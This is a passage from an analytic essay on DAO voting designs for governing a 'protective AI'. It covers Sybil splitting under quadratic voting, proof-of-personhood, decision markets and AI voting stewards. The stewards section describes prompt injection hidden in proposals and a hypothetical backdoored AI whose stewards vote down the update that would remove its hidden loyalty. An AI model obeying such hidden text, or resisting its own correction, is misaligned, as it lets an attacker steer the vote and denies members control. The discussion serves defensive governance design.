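Larger DAOs on the platform also tended to be less equal. A census of about 30,000 DAO communities on the main platforms, which Davó et al. cite, found the same link between size and concentration, though many DAOs of various sizes were egalitarian by design. This correlation cannot isolate the effect of the voting rule. Some other platforms use shares, which a DAO issues to the members it admits and which work much like Reputation.

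Reputation voting creates a new way to attack a DAO, because whoever controls the awards controls future votes. A group that holds 51 of a DAO's 100 reputation points can vote itself another 100, which gives it 151 of 200, or about 76 percent. A member can also secretly sell or rent out the key to their account, even though the votes themselves cannot be transferred. *Designing a Token Economy* (2026) adds that somebody has to measure reputation and keep it up to date, which adds work and gives attackers another target. In a protective AI's DAO, the early contributors would probably be the AI's developers, and reputation voting could keep them in charge long after the AI had millions of users.

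### Long token locks

Long token locks, such as Curve's, prevent people from voting with flash-loaned tokens and discourage them from buying tokens to vote and then selling. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* offers some theoretical support for locks, although its findings concern platform growth, which does not guarantee security. In its model of one large holder and many small ones, concentrated ownership slows growth, but less so when tokens are hard to trade and holders have long-term incentives. Voting data from major DAOs were consistent with these predictions.

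Locks favor whoever can wait longest. A common rule with a four-year maximum is:

Votes = tokens locked × (years locked ÷ 4)

Giving more votes to tokens that are locked for longer favors holders who won't need the money soon. A government that locks a million tokens for four years gets a million votes, while a member who might need the money sooner and locks the same number for one year gets 250,000. Bittensor's plan to award subnets to the people with the longest commitments has the same weakness. Locks also encourage members to hand their votes to intermediaries, which is how Convex came to hold a majority of the votes at Curve.

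### Quadratic voting and false identities

Quadratic voting reduces the advantage of wealth by giving each holder votes equal to the square root of their tokens. Someone with 100 tokens gets 10 votes and someone with 10,000 gets 100, so having 100 times the tokens gives only 10 times the votes. *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025) proves that this lowers the Gini coefficient of voting power if the set of voters is fixed.

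On a blockchain the set of voters is not fixed, because anyone can create more addresses. Suppose the holder of 10,000 tokens divides them equally among 100 false identities. Each has 100 tokens and therefore 10 votes, so together they have 1,000. In general, someone who splits *w* tokens among *n* addresses gets:

Votes = *n* × √(*w* ÷ *n*) = √(*n* × *w*)

With 10,000 addresses, the holder gets 10,000 votes, one for each token. Splitting further gives even more, until the transaction fees for each new address outweigh the gain. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, calculate the best an attacker can do. If creating an address and voting with it costs *c* tokens, then:

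Maximum votes ≈ *w* ÷ (2√*c*)

If each address costs 0.01 tokens, a holder of 10,000 tokens could get about 50,000 votes under a square-root rule by splitting the tokens across many addresses. That is 500 times as many votes as an honest holder would get with the same tokens at one address. Doubling the attacker's tokens also doubles the votes, so the square root no longer limits large holders who split their tokens. Bennett and colleagues prove that something similar happens under any rule based only on the balance at each address. Higher fees or a minimum balance reduce the attacker's votes per token, but the votes still grow in proportion to the tokens.

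They then took the ten most recent completed votes at each of five DAOs, as of April 2026, and calculated what it would cost to match all the votes cast.

| DAO | Average cost under one token, one vote | Average cost under quadratic voting, with tokens split |
|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 |
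| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 |

These estimates assume that honest voters keep their tokens together and that no additional voters turn out to oppose the attack. They also appear to count a delegate who votes for thousands of people as a single holder, which may understate the honest side's strength. But even if the estimated costs under quadratic voting were 100 times too low, an attack would still cost much less than under one token, one vote in every one of these DAOs. If honest members split their tokens too, voting power would again depend on wealth, and members would pay extra fees.

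### One person, one vote

A DAO can prevent this splitting only if it knows which addresses belong to the same person. Quadratic voting and one person, one vote therefore both need an identity system. One person, one vote is appealing for a protective AI because it would give votes to people who depend on the AI but own no tokens. *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (2023), a study of ten DAOs, found that voting power became more concentrated over time under token voting and less so under one person, one vote. With so few DAOs, the voting rule may not be the cause of this difference.

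Proof-of-personhood systems try to give each person exactly one credential. Bennett and colleagues discuss Worldcoin, which uses biometric scans; BrightID, which uses connections between people; and Gitcoin Passport, which collects evidence from a person's other accounts. All such systems trade off privacy, openness to people who cannot or will not enroll, and resistance to fraud. They limit an attacker only while obtaining enough credentials costs more than control of the DAO is worth.

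Under one person, one vote, it may not be hard for an attacker to get enough credentials to win. Suppose a protective AI has a million verified voters and 5 percent of them vote. Even if all 50,000 oppose the attacker, 50,001 false or purchased credentials are enough to win. At $50 each, they would cost about $2.5 million. If the same AI were instead governed by $500 million worth of tokens, with the same turnout, an attacker would need about $25 million worth at the listed price. One person, one vote would therefore be cheaper to attack in this example. The attacker could also pay real voters instead of using false credentials.

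The organization that issues credentials could capture the DAO at no cost by adding 50,001 invented people. It could also refuse credentials to a persecuted minority, or give the police a list of everyone who enrolled. Government identity documents may be the hardest for a private criminal to forge in large numbers, but they would give control of a protective AI's electorate to the officials the AI is supposed to check.

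Accepting credentials from several issuers prevents any one of them from shutting people out, but a person could then collect a credential from each and vote several times. The issuers could compare their records to prevent this, but that would reduce privacy. It would probably be better for several independent issuers to confirm each person jointly, using threshold control and revealing as little as possible about that person. This has the same weakness as dividing the keys to a model, since one government or supplier might influence enough of the issuers.

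Bennett and colleagues recommend combining rules. For example, a proposal might need both a majority of tokens and the support of a minimum number of verified people, so that neither money nor false identities alone would be enough to pass it. This makes sense for proposals to remove an AI's protections. It is more dangerous for urgent repairs, because an attacker who controlled either vote could block them.

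### Secret ballots

Of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, only Illuvium encrypted its votes and kept the count private until voting ended. In the others, anyone could follow the running total. Hiding the total makes last-minute voting less useful to an attacker, who cannot see how many votes are needed. Pahari and colleagues also cite research showing that private voting reduces herding, in which members copy a few influential voters.

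Hiding the running vote count from attackers also hides it from defenders. Moonwell's supporters could see that an attacker was ahead, and they overcame the lead. If the count had been secret, they might have found out only after the proposal passed. A DAO that hides its count therefore also needs a delay before execution and someone who can cancel the result.

Illuvium reveals each person's vote afterwards, so a buyer can still check whether a seller voted as agreed. Permanent secrecy would make bribery harder, provided voters also had no way to prove how they voted. It would not stop a dark DAO that controls the seller's key and casts the vote itself. It also would not prevent people from voting under false identities, and it could make those identities harder to find because investigators could no longer look for addresses that always vote alike.

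For a protective AI, the best reason for secret ballots is voter safety, since a government could punish citizens who publicly voted to keep protections it disliked. A reasonable rule would keep individuals' votes secret but publish delegates' votes, because people need to know how their delegates vote.

### Decision markets

A decision market uses traders' forecasts instead of votes. If a DAO is considering a new fee, for example, traders buy and sell its token in two markets. Trades in the first count only if the DAO adopts the fee, and trades in the second count only if it doesn't. The DAO adopts the fee if the token's price is higher in the first market. An attacker can't win just because most members are absent, since pushing up the price means buying overpriced tokens from anyone who disagrees. But moving the price may be cheap if few people trade.

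DAOstack tested a more limited version, in which members and outsiders bet in a market on whether a proposal would pass. If enough of the money was on success, the proposal needed only more votes for than against, instead of a majority of all voting power.

About 97 percent of the proposals that qualified for this easier route passed, according to Davó et al. The forecasts were partly self-fulfilling, because a successful bet also made the proposal easier to pass. The designers had expected independent forecasters to bet for profit, but 83 percent of the bets came from members betting on their own DAOs' proposals. Nearly a third of proposals received bets from their own authors. In practice, the market let wealthier members speed up their own proposals.

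A protective AI would pose a harder problem, because traders need a measurable result to bet on. The token's price would be a poor measure because it might rise if the AI gave up a protection in return for a government contract. The DAO could have traders forecast how often the AI will wrongly identify protesters, but somebody would have to report the true figure, and an attacker could target that person. Polymarket, a large betting site, refers disputed results to token holders of the UMA network. *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback* (Weiss, 2026) cites reporting that a few large holders often decide these disputes.

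### Buterin's proposals of 2026

Vitalik Buterin wants more DAOs, but of a different kind. In a January 19 post, he called treasuries run by token vote inefficient and vulnerable to capture (The Block, *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting*, 2026). He suggested narrower jobs for DAOs, such as settling insurance disputes, keeping lists of safe applications, raising money for short projects, and maintaining a project after its founders leave. A protective AI would eventually need to be maintained after its founders leave, too.

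Buterin also wanted better oracles, services that supply smart contracts with information about events in the outside world. An oracle run by token vote can never cost more to attack than all its tokens are worth, so it isn't safe to use for deciding who receives a larger sum.

In the same post, he said two problems hold DAOs back. Without privacy, he wrote, governance becomes "a social game," and members who have to make decisions every week soon lose interest. For the first problem, he suggested zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact, such as their right to vote, without revealing anything else. For the second, he suggested a limited use of AI to support human judgment.

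In February Buterin developed this into a plan for personal AI "stewards" that would each learn their owner's preferences and vote for them on routine matters. Zero-knowledge proofs, secure multi-party computation and trusted hardware would hide voters' identities and confidential information, partly to prevent bribery and coercion (Rodrigues, 2026, *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance*).

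Buterin's plan does not put one AI in charge of everyone, an idea he called dystopian and "doom-maximizing once AI becomes strong," according to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls 'AI governance' a "bad idea"* reports his earlier warning that if an AI handed out a DAO's money, applicants would write text designed to manipulate it. He preferred markets checked by human jurors at the time.

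### Objections to AI stewards

Manipulative text could work on stewards too. Suppose 10,000 members use stewards, and 7,000 of those stewards run on one company's model. If a sentence hidden in a proposal fools one of them, it might fool all 7,000. The company could also change thousands of votes with an update, or a government could order it to. Every measure based on addresses would show thousands of independent voters, even though one company could decide the result.

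Supporters can reply that members could choose stewards from different companies or run an open model on their own computers. The DAO could require trusted hardware to prove which model each steward uses, then limit the share of votes that any one model casts. This would help, but different models trained on the same data can still share weaknesses.

Others object to delegating votes to AI at all. Balietti and colleagues write that AI agents could end low turnout, but that people might lose control to agents that fail to notice changes outside the DAO. For example, a member might tell an AI steward to support cooperation with the police. After a coup, the steward could keep voting that way until the member remembered to change the instruction.

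BeTrueCore, a project still at the design stage, argues in *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* that people should vote directly and in secret while AI only reads the records. It is promoting its own system as the alternative, which would ask each participant for seven decisions a day, although Buterin complained that even weekly decisions drive people away.

Members would also have trouble checking that a steward followed their instructions. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, reviewed 118 papers on AI agents and blockchains and found no unified approach to securing agents that take part in governance. They note that current methods can mathematically check a simple program against its specification, but not a language model with 13 billion weights.

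The strongest reply is that most DAO token holders now either do not vote or leave it to a delegate, so a steward that follows its owner's wishes most of the time could be an improvement, especially if it asks the owner about anything important. But somebody has to decide which proposals are routine, and attackers would try to make harmful ones look routine.

Using stewards to govern a protective AI adds a circular problem, because members may rely on a compromised AI to tell them whether it is compromised. Suppose version 12 of the AI has a hidden loyalty to a minister, and version 13 would remove it. If the members' stewards also run on version 12, they may advise against the update or vote it down. A DAO could reduce this danger by barring the governed AI, and other models from the same developer, from advising or voting on its updates. People should also vote in person on any change to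 the AI's central protections, even if that lowers turnout.

### The 2026 dispute over whether DAOs have failed

In June 2026 Ali Yahya, a partner at a16z crypto, wrote that the industry had spent ten years learning that "direct democracy is a bad idea." Coinlive reports that he called DAOs a failed experiment but thought poor timing might be to blame. He saw promise in elected representatives, two-chamber systems, and AI agents that do the work people avoid. Jake Brukhman, head of the investment firm CoinFund, replied that real governance had turned out to happen almost everywhere except on the blockchain.

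Simon Hudson disagreed that DAOs were dead, though he told Weiss that many people had "been burned by them." His project, Botto, has a DAO that manages an AI artist and has earned millions from the artist's work. Hudson has a reason to defend DAOs, while Yahya and Brukhman invest in crypto companies and could profit from new designs. Pahari and colleagues found that Botto is among the DAOs that vote on a website and rely on a trusted party to carry out the result, which gives some support to Brukhman's view.

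Recent events mostly support the critics. *ENS Proposal Signals Retreat from DAO Governance Model* reports that Yuga Labs, Tally, SingularityNET and Jupiter Exchange replaced community governance with control by founders or boards within about a year, complaining of slow and dysfunctional voting. ForkLog's *'Good' or 'nothing'?* describes empty forums and votes that barely reach quorum, though the experts it consulted disagreed about the future.

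A quorum offers little protection if the people running a vote can lower it when too few members take part. Harrison (2026), in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol*, reports that Abracadabra's shutdown proposal passed only on the second attempt, after the project cut the quorum from 3 billion tokens to 300 million, worth about $26,000.

Defenders of DAOs can answer that these failures mostly concern everyday management, which Buterin also wants to reduce. Even if token holders are bad at setting interest rates every week, they may still be a useful check on the people who set them. A protective AI's members might need to vote only a few times a year, on its principles, its operators and major updates. Handing control back to founders or a board may well make an organization faster, but for a protective AI it would put a few people back in control, which the DAO was supposed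 to prevent.
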